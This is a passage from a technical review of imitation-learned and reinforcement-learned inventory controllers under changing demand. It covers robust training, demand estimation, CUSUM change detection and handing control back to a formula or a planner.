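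The analysis of the memory supports the same conclusion. At short delivery times, its internal state separates quiet days from busy ones. With ten-day delivery, the two are mixed and the state mostly follows stock levels, which both networks already received as inputs. Training may explain more of the gap than memory does. Several runs were still improving when training stopped, the ten-day network without memory was the furthest from finished, and each network was trained only once per delivery time.

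Both networks began as clones of an (s,S) rule that orders up to 91, which is about right for a three-day delivery time but far too high when orders arrive immediately. After five million steps of reinforcement learning on switching demand, they beat the tuned rule at every delivery time. Cloning a poor expert did not limit their final performance, in contrast to the fine-tuned clone in gym-invmgmt, whose further training used only stationary demand. Haines and Baisa didn't report how the clones performed before reinforcement learning. The switching process was the same in training and testing, so the experiment shows what a controller can learn about changes it was trained on, but not how it handles new ones.

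A clone's task is easier when its input includes the demand regime. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes an experiment on pricing perishable stock in which every controller's input includes the current regime, one of four. Seven methods, including behaviour cloning, learned only from recorded decisions. Three cautious reinforcement-learning methods reached about 92% of the optimal result, giving up some of plain imitation's performance for robustness. When the penalty for spoiled stock rose from \$2 to \$10 per unit, all seven methods dropped to between 48% and 53%. Demand followed the same regimes in both cases, but the higher penalty made the recorded decisions worse examples to learn from. A clone can therefore fail this badly without any new demand pattern.

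### A clone that appears to hold up

The strongest apparent counterexample is *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Two-Echelon Inventory Control* (Modi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated factory makes five products from one raw material. One network decides how much to produce and another how much material to buy. Both networks first learned to copy a rule that orders enough to bring stock up to a target level, then trained by reinforcement learning on demand with a fixed mean of 5 units per product per day. During the second stage, a penalty discouraged the production network from making less of a product when demand for it was higher.

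That penalty could matter a great deal when demand changes. Stationary demand gives a network little evidence of how to respond to a large increase, but the penalty at least pushes it to raise production. Without the penalty, production fell as demand rose in 15% of cases. Modi and colleagues did not test the network without the penalty under changed demand, so the penalty's effect there is unknown.

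On stationary demand, the trained networks had 2.2% lower costs than the original rule and met 99.1% of demand. Modi and colleagues then raised demand by 400% for five days in a 250-day test. The factory lost 190.5 units of sales and quickly returned to its usual stock levels. Demand over those five days was about 625 units, so if all the losses occurred then, the factory failed to meet nearly a third of it.

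The average daily cost in this test was 86.22, slightly below the 88.64 in the ordinary evaluation, probably because the spike emptied the shelves and reduced holding costs. There is no result for the original rule under the same spike, so the test shows that the networks recover but not that they recover better than the rule they copied. The spike also ended after five days, and production takes three days. A lasting rise would have tested whether the networks could find a new target, which a short spike doesn't require.

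The second test used 365 days of real Walmart sales, a kind of data the networks had never trained on. The networks' total cost was \$17,675, 5.6% less than the original rule's \$18,721. They lost 4,539 units of sales, which Modi and colleagues describe as a deliberate trade against the cost of holding safety stock.

This result depends on the price of a lost sale, which the paper gives as 1 in the text and 10 in its table of parameters. At 10 per unit, the lost sales alone would have cost \$45,390, more than twice the reported total. Another experiment in the paper, in which the two networks pursued separate goals, is consistent with a price of 10, since it lost 10,719.5 units and had a total return of −107,398. The Walmart test must therefore have used a lower price or counted lost sales differently. At a price of 10, the original rule might well have performed better. The paper also gives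 no result for either network after cloning alone, before reinforcement learning.

The 44-day server test by Sinclair and colleagues is better evidence that a policy trained from an expert can cope with some drift, although that policy learned from scores instead of copying actions.

### Delivery and routing

*Deep Q-Learning for Same-Day Delivery with Vehicles and Drones* (2019) offers a useful way to test how quickly performance falls as demand moves away from the training data. It concerns reinforcement learning rather than imitation, but the same test would work for a cloned controller. One policy was trained on delivery requests spread evenly over the area, and another on requests spread unevenly. Both were then tested on a series of mixtures that moved step by step from one pattern to the other. A second series did the same for requests spread evenly or unevenly over the day.

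At each end of a series, the policy trained on the demand pattern tested there did better. The policy trained on the uneven pattern seemed more robust when the location of requests changed, perhaps because it had seen a wider range of situations, but it did significantly worse than the other policy when their timing changed. A comparison of just two results, such as 95% against 33%, would not show that more varied training data helped with one kind of change but not the other, or whether a clone fails gradually or all at once.

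Copying a clairvoyant planner worked well in ride-hailing. In *Learning-based Online Optimization for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Fleet Control*, the learned policies beat a greedy rule in every test on Manhattan data, by up to 17.1%. A method that planned against sampled future requests was unstable and often did worse than the greedy rule. The clinic result was the reverse, with planning against sampled futures giving the best clone. One difference is that the fleet policy learns the inputs to an optimiser, which still makes the final decisions and can keep vehicle routes consistent even when the predictions are off. The 17.1% is a gain over the greedy rule, though, and doesn't measure how much the policy's performance drops as requests move away from its training data.

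*Combinatorial Optimization and Machine Learning for Dynamic Inventory Routing* (2024) applies the same idea to deciding which customers to restock and by which route. The expert replans each recorded episode with full knowledge of demand, and the objective weights the expert's decisions by the states the learned policy reaches. Like DAgger, this prepares the policy for its own deviations but not for demand unlike that in the recorded episodes.

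According to the benchmark paper *MixRoute* (2026), almost all neural solvers for vehicle routing train on customer demands drawn from one uniform distribution. The benchmark provides 179 test settings outside the usual training distribution, in which customer locations, demand, vehicle capacity or delivery windows change. "Demand" here means how much each customer wants on a given tour, so these tests don't cover trends or jumps in demand over time.

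*MixRoute* highlights demand relative to capacity, which stock benchmarks should also report. Doubling every customer's order doesn't change the best routes if vehicle capacity also doubles, but it requires many more tours if capacity stays the same. In Modi and colleagues' factory, the 400% spike raised mean demand to 25 units per product per day, exactly the production limit. A slightly larger rise that lasted would have caused growing shortages under any controller, so comparing a clone only with its own earlier score would make unavoidable losses look like the clone's failure.

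## Preparing the controller for demand that will change

A clone that orders up to 70 has the old mean demand built into its weights. A designer who expects demand to change can avoid this in several ways, and the first decision is what the clone should output.

### An order or a demand estimate

The clones of the shop's expert have all output an order. A clone can instead output numbers that a formula or an optimiser turns into an order. Gawas and colleagues call the first approach action imitation and the second parameter prediction. In the shop, the clone would supply an estimate $m$ of mean demand, and the order-up-to formula $S(m)\approx 3m+1.28\sqrt{3m}$ would supply the target:

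$$S(20)\approx 60+1.28\times 7.7\approx 70,\qquad S(30)\approx 90+1.28\times 9.5\approx 102.$$

Once the estimate of mean demand reaches 30, the formula gives the correct target, near 102, even if the training record never contained a target close to that. The formula already specifies how the target depends on mean demand. A clone that outputs orders has to learn this from examples, and a record of steady demand has hardly any.

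The estimate still has to change when demand does. If a network learns to forecast from a record of steady demand, its best forecast is 20 whatever customers bought last week, because past demand in that record carries no information about future demand. The target would then stay at 70 even if demand shifted. An average of recent demand avoids this because it is calculated directly from what customers bought.

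For parameter prediction, Gawas and colleagues describe a loss that compares costs. If $\xi$ is the demand that occurred, $a^*$ the expert's decision and $\pi(x)$ the decision that follows from the clone's parameters, the loss is the regret

$$C(x,\pi(x),\xi)-C(x,a^*,\xi).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the clone, so minimising average regret also minimises average cost. The clone therefore keeps its safety stock even if the expert is clairvoyant, whereas averaging that expert's orders would remove it. When the predicted parameters enter the optimiser's constraints, the loss also needs a penalty for plans that turn out infeasible.

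Parameter prediction requires running an optimiser at every decision. This is not a problem when the optimiser is a one-line formula, but in the clinic it would bring back the eleven seconds per call that cloning was meant to save. One compromise is to predict the parameters of an easier problem that a solver can finish quickly.

The formula can also be wrong for the shop because it assumes that customers wait for missing items. Alvo and colleagues cite a finding that only 9–22% of shoppers will postpone a purchase when a store has run out. They compared the two kinds of output on weekly sales from an Ecuadorian grocer, using 32,768 sales histories and delivery times of four to six weeks. One network turned recent demand and past orders directly into a new order. Another forecast the distribution of demand until delivery, and a rule then ordered up to a chosen percentile of that distribution.

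When customers didn't wait, the direct network earned up to 22% more than the best version of the forecasting rule. The rule subtracts all expected demand from future stock, including demand from customers who will find the shelf empty and take nothing, so it underestimates future stock and orders too much. When customers did wait, the direct network and the best version of the rule performed about equally, so the earnings gap seems to come more from the rule than from the forecasts.

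The test weeks came after the training weeks, so the comparison covers seasons and gradual drift. It doesn't cover a sudden shock, because Alvo and colleagues excluded all sales data from after an earthquake in April 2016. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) also found that learning orders directly worked better than forecasting demand first when demand was realistic and non-stationary. For a shop whose customers wait for out-of-stock items, the formula is the safer choice, since it gives the right target at mean demand levels that weren't in the network's training data.

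### How wide a range to train on

A clone that outputs orders can learn to respond to demand only if demand varies in training. Running DAgger with a new demand process in each round can supply that variety. A firm with many products may already have it in its records. If some products sell 30 units a day, one network trained on all the firm's products can learn what to order when another product's demand rises from 20 to 30. The training data would still contain few sudden jumps, and the network needs recent demand among its inputs to recognise the new level.

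Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence on the width of the range. In *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management*, they trained one network for a family of stock problems. Mean demand ranged from 2 to 12 units per period, delivery took up to ten periods, and a lost sale cost between 2 and 100 times as much as holding a unit for one period. The network receives these parameters as inputs, along with the current stock and the orders on the way.

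Training took five rounds, each with 50,000 randomly drawn sets of parameters. For each set, the program visited 100 stock states, tried up to 16 order quantities in each, and simulated the results if the current policy placed the later orders. The cheapest quantity became the label for that state, and a new network learned to predict the labels. This is reinforcement learning, but each round amounts to cloning an expert that searches by simulation.

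Although the single network covers so many problems, its costs on 35 of them were on average only 0.2% higher than those of networks trained for one problem each. This is possible because the network is given the parameters, since a policy that can't distinguish demand levels has to compromise between them.

Temizöz and colleagues also trained networks on a narrower and a wider range, with the same number of training examples. The table compares the networks' costs with those of a capped order-up-to rule, which limits the size of each order. The team tuned this rule separately for each problem. Negative numbers mean the network had lower costs.

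| Training range | Training time | Penalty 39 | Penalty 99 | Seven-period demand cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty to 50, mean to 12 | 12 hours | −1.0% | +2.9% | −4.5% |
| Penalty to 100, mean to 12 | 16 hours | −0.9% | −0.5% | −4.4% |
| Penalty to 200, mean to 25 | 24 hours | −0.7% | −0.4% | −1.9% |

Throughout the middle range, the network trained on the wide range was somewhat less accurate than the one trained on the middle range, probably because the same number of examples had to cover more cases. The loss was largest when delivery times were random and a later order could arrive before an earlier one. In that case, the middle-range network was 1.3% cheaper than the rule and the wide-range network was 1.5% more expensive. But the narrow-range network did worse as soon as the penalty fell outside its training range. More computing can reduce the accuracy lost by training on a wide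 range, so Temizöz and colleagues favour wide bounds when little is known about the true parameters.

Outside the training range, performance fell gradually at first. The network trained on means up to 12 was still 0.4% cheaper than the tuned rule at a mean of 13, but it was 0.1% more expensive at 15 and 6.9% at 20. Parameters that determine the number of inputs, such as delivery time, have a hard limit. The network has no input for an order that takes eleven periods to arrive, so it can't run when deliveries take that long or longer.

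A clone that has to infer the mean from past demand can fail more abruptly. Suppose the shop trains one on means from 10 to 30. In training, even a history that averages 34 comes from a mean of at most 30, so the clone learns to attribute any excess over 30 to random variation. If mean demand then rises to 40, its target may reach only 102 when it should be 134, costing the shop about 164 per period instead of 19. Estimating the mean with a plain average of past demand avoids this limit.

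### Rules built into the network

Operations researchers have proved many properties of good ordering rules, for example that a larger inventory position calls for a smaller order. Maggiar and colleagues build such properties into a policy network and report that this made the network more robust outside its training data in an example with realistic demand. The same constraints could be built into a cloned controller, but some help more than others when demand changes.

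Requiring that orders never fall when recent demand rises would rule out the worst responses, and Modi and colleagues used a penalty for this purpose. But a clone that always orders up to 70 meets this requirement. Forcing the order to fall by exactly one unit for each extra unit in the inventory position would rule out "order what customers took last period", but it would not determine the target.

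It helps more to give the network the inventory position divided by recent mean demand and have it output the order divided by the same number. Trained on a record with mean demand of 20, the network learns to aim for a position of 3.5 times mean demand. When mean demand is 30, its target is 105 instead of 102, which adds less than 1 to the cost per period. The clone doesn't need examples of higher demand, but the average must keep up with demand as it changes. The method is less accurate if demand becomes more or less variable relative to its mean.

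Alvo and colleagues designed a network for a warehouse that supplies many stores. The network applies the same weights to every store, so what it learns from one store's demand carries over to the others. With 20 to 50 stores, it did better after training on four demand scenarios than an ordinary network did after 256. The demand distributions never changed in this experiment, so the result shows that the network needs less data but doesn't test whether it can handle a shift in demand. The network could also help when one store's demand rises to the level of a busier store's, as long as its inputs describe each store's current demand.

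A designer can also use a simple rule to set the order and have the network learn only a correction to add to it. This limits the damage a bad network can do. If the rule targets $S(m)$ with an up-to-date estimate and the correction can shift that target by at most 10 units, the cost at a mean of 30 can't exceed about 31, compared with 17 for the rule alone.

The same limit prevents the network from fully correcting an outdated rule. If the rule always orders up to 70, the largest correction raises the target to 80, and the cost is still 97. Without a limit, the correction could raise the target to 102, but the network would then need training on varied demand like any other. This design is not enough by itself, since the heuristic with a learned correction in Barati and Hu's benchmark also did worse when demand changed.

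### Training on cost instead of actions

Squared error penalizes a shortage and a surplus of the same size equally, although the shortage costs the shop more. Alvo and colleagues avoid this by training a policy on the cost of its own orders, which requires the designer to know how stock moves.

The training works backwards from costs to the network's weights. Changing a weight $\theta$ changes each order $a_t$, and through the orders it changes later stock. With $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t,\xi_t)$ as before, the effect passes from one period to the next by

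$$\frac{dx_{t+1}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\,\frac{dx_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{da_t}{d\theta}.$$

Standard software applies this rule through a whole demand trace and adds up the effect on cost. It then averages this effect over many traces and adjusts $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the average cost.

In the shop, suppose the policy has only one adjustable number, its target $S$. Raising $S$ by one unit then changes the average cost by

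$$P(D\le S)-9\,P(D>S),$$

which changes sign at the 90th percentile of demand. Training settles at 70, safety stock included, without a single label.

If half the demand traces have a mean of 20 and half have a mean of 30, a policy with one target settles at 98, the best single target. Averaging the two experts' orders would give 86. To do better than 98, the policy needs demand history as an input.

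Alvo and colleagues also found their method easy to tune. They tested it on six small problems with known optimal costs, and with each of the twelve settings they tried, there was no measurable gap between its costs and the optimum on any of the six. An earlier study had used a standard reinforcement-learning method on the same problems and reported costs 3.0% to 6.7% above the optimum, after picking the best of 250 settings for each problem.

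None of this helps if every trace has the same mean, because a policy trained on cost at a mean of 20 ends up with the same target of 70 as the clone. The replayed demand also has to be independent of the orders. If stockouts drive customers away, the simulator must include that response, or the policy will learn to allow stockouts whose full cost was left out of its training.

### Estimating demand in use

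A policy that takes mean demand as an input needs a current value for it while running. In Temizöz and colleagues' procedure, "Train, then Estimate and Decide", the network's weights stay fixed after training, and only the input estimates of demand and delivery change.

The estimates have to come from sales, and on a day when the shelf runs out, sales show only that demand was at least as high as the stock. Treating those sales as demand would make the estimate too low, which would lead to smaller orders and more stockouts. Temizöz and colleagues therefore use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which statisticians developed for lifetimes that a study observes only in part. For whole-number demand, it takes the form

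$$\hat P(D>x)=\prod_{d=0}^{x}\Big(1-\frac{n_d}{r_d}\Big).$$

Here $r_d$ is the number of days on which demand was at least $d$ and stock was high enough to show whether demand was exactly $d$, and $n_d$ is the number of those days on which it was. A day when stock sold out at 15 units still counts as evidence about every demand level below 15. The network receives the mean and standard deviation of the estimated distribution.

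The table shows how much less profit the policy made when it had to estimate the parameters than when it was given their true values. Each run started with no observations.

| What the policy had to estimate | Loss over 200 periods | Loss over 2,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Independent demand, penalty 9 | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| Independent demand, penalty 99 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Demand with a cycle of 3 to 7 periods | 4.1–5.0% | 0.6–0.9% |
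| Demand and random delivery times | 2.0–3.0% | 0.3–0.6% |

Temizöz and colleagues also tested the policy on a published set of problems with unknown demand, for which other researchers had designed six learning methods. In 60 of 64 comparisons, the policy earned more than whichever of the six did best on that problem. It lost three of the other comparisons and tied one, all on problems with highly variable demand, a high penalty and a delivery time of one period.

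They also prove a bound on the damage from poor estimates. If $d_t$ measures how far the estimated parameters misstate the costs and stock movements of a single period, the average cost over $T$ periods changes by at most

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1+\frac{T-t}{2}\Big)d_t.$$

Early errors get more weight because they affect more later periods. If the error is constant, the bound grows with $T$, but if the past's effect on the stock system fades at a steady rate, the weights become constant. In the experiments, the losses stayed far below the bound.

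The demand law did not change during any of these runs (a repeating cycle counts as one law). The results therefore show how fast the policy learns an unknown demand level, but give little evidence of how well it handles a change in a level it has already learned. The policy is also trained as if the parameters will stay fixed, so it never builds up stock in case demand jumps.

The choice of demand estimator matters most after demand changes. If the estimator weights all past days equally and the shop's demand jumps from 20 to 30 after 1,000 days, the estimate is still only 25 after another 1,000 days. An average over recent days recovers faster but is noisier. With the order-up-to formula, a 100-day average costs the shop more than 5,000 in total after the jump, while a 20-day average costs about 1,300. When demand is steady, the 20-day average costs about 1 more per day than the 100-day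 average, so it saves money overall if demand jumps this far even once in ten years.

Averages also lag behind trends. If demand grows by half a unit every day, a 20-day average keeps the target about 17 units too low for as long as the growth lasts. To correct this, the controller needs a forecast that extends the trend.

A controller could instead keep learning its ordering rule during use. According to *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026), existing methods that do this for changing environments typically require advance knowledge of the amount of change or assume a finite number of states and actions. In stock control, the number of states grows exponentially with the delivery time. Estimating a few demand parameters for a fixed policy avoids that problem.

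### Guarding against a bounded set of changes

Estimates only help after demand has changed. *Distributionally robust* methods prepare for a change beforehand. The designer chooses a set of possible demand distributions and trains the policy to have the lowest cost under the worst of them. With one fixed target and a set of Poisson distributions whose means run from 20 to 30, the shop would solve

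$$\min_S\;\max_{20\le m\le 30}\;C_m(S),$$

where $C_m(S)$ is the cost per period at mean $m$. The answer is a target of 92, which costs 32 at a mean of 20 and 31 at a mean of 30.

Designers often describe such a set by a centre and a radius, measured in *Wasserstein distance*. This is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Between daily demands with means of 20 and 30 it is 10 units, so a radius of 5 around the old demand would include a mean of 25 but exclude 30. No data from the future can fix the radius. The designer has to base it on past changes or on what planners consider plausible, and a wider set costs more:

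| Means in the set | Target | Guaranteed cost | Cost if the mean rises to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 only | 70 | 14 | 450 |
| 20 to 25 | 80 | 20 | 360 |
| 20 to 30 | 92 | 32 | 252 |
| 20 to 40 | 117 | 57 | 57 |

In the last three rows, the shop pays the guaranteed cost even if demand stays at 20 forever.

When demand moves outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies, but the shop's extra cost is still limited. Each extra unit of total demand over three periods raises the cost by at most 9, so each unit by which the daily mean exceeds the set adds at most 27 per period. With a target of 92, a daily mean of 32 leads to a cost of 58, well above the guaranteed cost of 32 but below the limit of 86. Calculating this limit requires knowing how far demand has moved, which the designer didn't know when choosing the set.

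The target of 92 protects the shop as soon as demand jumps to 30, before any average can reflect the change. But while demand is steady, it costs 18 more per period than a target of 70. After 72 periods, that extra cost exceeds the 1,300 that the jump costs the shop if its controller uses a 20-day average. Keeping the target at 92 permanently is therefore worthwhile only if jumps are frequent or a shortage does far more harm than it does here.

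In the robotics paper *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) separate the clone's own errors from outside disturbances and errors in the system model. They object to guarantees that assume the uncertainty lies in a known bounded set or follows a standard family of distributions, because such assumptions are often too cautious and describe the real uncertainty poorly.

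Their design has two layers. The clone's training penalises errors that the system would amplify, and a separate adaptive controller counteracts disturbances while the system runs. The resulting guarantee is also a set, but it describes how far the distribution of the system's states can stray. It follows from the controller's design and needs no samples, though it depends on assumptions about the system. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add safety constraints and test the approach on a simulated drone that has to avoid unsafe areas.

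The second layer would be hard to transfer to the shop. A motor can counteract a gust of wind almost immediately, but an order placed after a surge in demand arrives two periods later, and the shop can't place a negative order after a slump. An adaptive layer could correct for a lasting change in mean demand, but the demand estimate already does this.

"Robust" can also refer to a change unrelated to demand. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) deals with records that contain the expert's actions but show states in different proportions than the expert would normally visit them. It explicitly excludes changes in how the system behaves. For a stock clone, its method could correct a record with too many quiet days, but the labels would still be based on a target of 70.

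### Which change each choice handles

Most of these choices can be combined. A shop could feed recent average demand into a policy trained to minimize cost across many demand levels, and raise the target slightly to cover jumps that the average will be slow to reflect.

| Design choice | Change it handles | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demand estimate completed by a formula | A lasting change in level, of any size | Customers who don't wait; a slow estimate |
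| Varied demand in training | Levels, trends, seasons and jumps like those in training | Demand outside the range, or changes that the inputs don't reveal |
| Orders and stock scaled by recent demand | A change in level with similar relative variation | A change in variability alone |
| Limited correction to a simple rule | Whatever the rule itself handles | An outdated rule |
| Training on cost | Changes present in the replayed traces | Traces with one demand level; fixed charges per order |
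| Estimates fed to a policy trained on many parameters | Lasting changes within the trained range | Frequent jumps; delivery times beyond the trained maximum |
| Robust target | A sudden change within the chosen set, from the first day | Larger changes; high cost while demand is steady |

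## Running the controller: detecting change and handing back control

A clone with a fixed target keeps ordering up to 70 until someone stops it. After mean demand rises to 30, every period of delay costs the shop 163 more than necessary, so the operator needs a test that raises an alarm quickly. Low stock alone is a poor signal, because a lost shipment, bad orders by the clone and higher demand all cause it. Demand is a better signal because the clone's mistakes can't affect it, as long as customers don't react to stockouts. An alarm based on demand therefore points to a demand-induced shift.

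### A running total of excess demand

The standard tool is the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which adds up small pieces of evidence over many days. To look for a rise from 20 to 30, the shop would do the following:

1. Start a total $C$ at zero.
2. Each evening, add the day's demand and subtract 25, the midpoint between the two means.
3. If the total is negative, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds 12.

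In symbols, with $d_t$ for the day's demand,

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+d_t-25).$$

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the general form, which subtracts the usual mean plus half the shift the test should detect. Old evidence that demand was normal would delay the alarm, so the reset discards it.

At a mean of 20, the total tends to fall by 5 a day and stays near zero. At a mean of 30, it tends to rise by 5 a day, so on three average days it reaches 5, 10 and then 15, which triggers the alarm. With random demand, the average delay is also about three days, and a false alarm occurs about once in 1,000 days. A designer can compute such rates with software, such as the function for Poisson counts documented in Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl*.

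A rise from 20 to 22 takes far longer to detect than a rise to 30, because each day at the new mean adds on average only $22\ln 1.1-2\approx 0.097$ nats of evidence, compared with 2.2. A common cautious limit is $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ nats, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms. Reaching that limit takes roughly 70 days after a rise to 22. But false alarms at this limit are rarer than one in 10,000 days, and lowering it until they occur about once in 1,000 days cuts the delay to about 37 days.

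The slow alarm is less costly than it seems. At a mean of 22, a target of 70 costs only about 6 more per period than the right target, so 70 periods of delay cost about 420. After the rise to 30, three periods of delay cost about 490, and the shop incurs this cost two periods later because of the delivery time.

The test also has to suit the shift. The test for a mean of 30 would take more than 100 periods to detect a shift to 22, because its total still tends to fall at that mean. The test for 22, with the lower limit, detects a shift to 30 in about five periods. A shop can run both, plus a mirror-image test for falling demand, but each test adds false alarms, about one a day for a firm with 1,000 products.

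CUSUM requires the old mean and a guess at the new one. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Restart*, describe a method that needs neither. It compares the distribution of recent demand with the distribution since the last restart, and discards the old data if the share of days with demand below any level differs by more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2T^2/\delta)}{n_{\text{old}}}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2T^2/\delta)}{n_{\text{new}}}},$$

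where $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of days in the two samples, $T$ is the horizon and $\delta$ the allowed probability of error. This finds changes in variability as well as in the mean. The price is speed. For $T=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the rise from 20 to 30 would typically take at least 150 days to cross the threshold, even with unlimited old data. A firm that can name the changes it fears should test for those directly.

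### When the shop records only sales

So far the shop has known its demand because customers wait. If they leave instead and nobody records what they wanted, the shop knows only its sales, which can't exceed its stock. Statisticians call such demand *censored*.

Suppose the shop still orders up to 70, and demand rises from exactly 20 a day to exactly 30. On the first day there are 30 units on the shelf, and the shop sells them all. Only 20 arrive on each of the next two days, so it sells 20 and turns away ten customers each day. Then the 30 units that replace the first day's sales arrive, and the pattern repeats:

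| Day after the rise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sales | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Total computed from demand | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Total computed from sales | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The test on sales never raises an alarm. An inventory position of 70 has to cover three days, so sales can't average more than 23.3 a day, which is below the 25 that the test subtracts. Random demand could still trigger an alarm eventually. If the shop noticed the problem some other way and used average sales to reset its target, it would set the target at about 81 instead of 102.

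A test that counts stockouts would raise an alarm within days, because the shelf is now empty every evening, whereas at the old mean this happened in about one period in ten. The test wouldn't show how far demand had risen, though. To learn that, the shop has to hold more stock. The censored-demand version of the method by Chen and colleagues therefore always stocks the highest level that the data haven't yet ruled out. The shop can then work out from its sales how every lower level would have performed, but it pays extra holding costs while the method learns.

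*Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* explains that this can still miss a rise in demand. Once a method has ruled out high stock levels, demand can rise in a way that barely changes costs at the levels still in use. When orders arrive immediately, the paper's algorithm handles this by stocking the maximum at random times. With a delivery delay, every return from the maximum to a normal level interrupts the long runs needed to estimate costs, so the algorithm for that case uses the bowl shape of the cost curve instead. If the best level has moved above the current one, the cost must have changed at the old best level or at the current level, and the shop can observe both.

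### A clone that stops itself

A demand test does not detect unfamiliar stock positions, delivery delays or other changes in how the system moves. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies clones that stop when their training no longer determines what to do. The learner has the expert's states and actions from a training environment, and only the expert's states from the new one. The expert follows the same policy in both environments, but how actions lead to new states may differ in any way.

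The learner must return a clone and a rule for when the clone stops. The clone should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new environment it should perform almost as well as the expert until it stops. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a clone that never stops meets the first and one that always stops immediately meets the second.

For deterministic policies, the algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

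1. Keep every policy in the family that agrees with the expert on all the training data.
2. Choose one of them as the clone.
3. Use the state records from the new environment to choose a small set of the others as *validators*.
4. Run the clone as long as all validators would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The first step keeps the expert's true policy, but the learner doesn't know which of the kept policies it is. So on nearly every record, at least one validator has to disagree with the clone no later than the true policy would. A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. If we draw $K$ validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution, the probability that the challenger alone disagrees first is at most $1/(K+1)$. Combined with a result from game theory, this bound gives a way to choose validators that works on average against every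 possible challenger.

With $n$ episodes from each environment, the probability of stopping in training and the extra cost in the new environment (as a share of the largest possible episode cost) both shrink roughly like $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the family. Episode length has no separate effect. But the constants are large. With 1,000 policies, 95% confidence and the algorithm's tolerance set to 0.1, the formula gives about 39,000 demonstrations to keep stops below 5% of training episodes. With the same number of state records from the new environment, the extra cost could still be a quarter of the maximum. For experts that act partly at random, the clone stops when its accumulated disagreement with a validator passes a threshold, and the data requirement grows faster.

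The main drawback is that the clone may stop too early. Unless the change is small, nothing limits how often it stops in the new environment, so it could hand back control on the first day of every episode and still satisfy the guarantee.

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on LunarLander, a simulation of a craft landing on a pad. The clone learned from 30 landings without wind, and the new environment added wind and a stronger push at the start. From a pool of policies that roughly fitted the demonstrations, they chose as validators the three that disagreed most with the clone on 30 windy landings. Over 20 trials with a suitable threshold, there were almost no handovers without wind and many with it, and landings in the wind went better when the expert took over than when the clone stayed in control. Because they chose the validators with a heuristic, the test supports the idea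 of validators more than it supports the theorem.

In the shop, "order 70 minus the position" and "order what customers took last period" would both pass the first step. If one is the clone and the other a validator, the clone stops on the morning a shipment goes missing, because the two rules then disagree and the choice between them matters. But after a rise in mean demand the rules still agree, so the clone keeps ordering. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the old expert would have done the same.

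The paper has an extension for experts that differ between the two environments, but the extension's bound depends on how well a single policy in the family can match both. No policy with one fixed target can match both an expert that orders up to 70 and one that orders up to 102. State-only records are also less useful to the shop than to a car maker. The shop's state includes its orders on the way, so anyone with such records could read the expert's orders from them and train on those orders.

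### Who orders after the alarm

A car can pull over, but a shop that stops ordering runs out of stock. Whoever takes over from the clone must also deal with the results of its last two orders. Goel and colleagues therefore also measure cost over the whole episode when the expert takes over, so that the total includes costs the clone's orders cause after the handover.

The fastest replacement is the order-up-to formula with a new estimate of the mean, based only on the days since the running total was last zero. With three days of data, the standard error is about 3 for the mean and 10 for the target. Even so, the expected cost falls from 180 per period to about 27. After ten days of data it falls to about 20, compared with 17 for an expert that knows the new mean. Including the delay before the alarm, the jump to 30 costs the shop roughly 600 in total, compared with 1,300 for the 20-day average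 that runs without an alarm.

This response is dangerous after a one-time purchase. When the builder takes 40 extra units, demand is 60, the total jumps by 35 and the alarm sounds that evening. An estimate from that single day would set a target of about 197. If one day could add at most 10 to the total, the alarm would need at least two high days to sound, and true alarms would be delayed very little. A planner who took the builder's phone call could also dismiss the alarm. For this reason, it makes sense to send alarms to a person first, provided that there are few enough to check and that the formula places the orders in the meantime.

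A slow optimiser makes more sense when no simple formula fits, as in a network with shared capacity. The optimiser is fast enough for a few products with daily orders. But if it plans against a demand distribution, it needs the same new demand estimate after an alarm that the formula would need.

Retraining takes longest, nearly a day for the clinic's 30-future clone, so the formula or the optimiser should place the orders while the designer recomputes the expert, replaces the old labels and fits a new clone. The new clone should take over only if it beats the formula or optimiser standing in for it on simulated demand at the new level, including levels somewhat above and below the estimate. Retraining isn't worth the effort if the new level won't last long enough for the new clone to justify it. A policy that takes a demand estimate as an input doesn't need retraining while demand stays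 within the range it was trained on, because the alarm only has to restart the estimator.

### What any adaptive controller can achieve

Recent theory shows limits on how well any of these responses can work when demand keeps changing. The limits apply to *dynamic regret*, the total extra cost compared with a controller that always uses the best target for the current demand distribution. Let $T$ be the number of periods and $S$ the number of stretches with an unchanged demand distribution, so $S=1$ means stationary demand.

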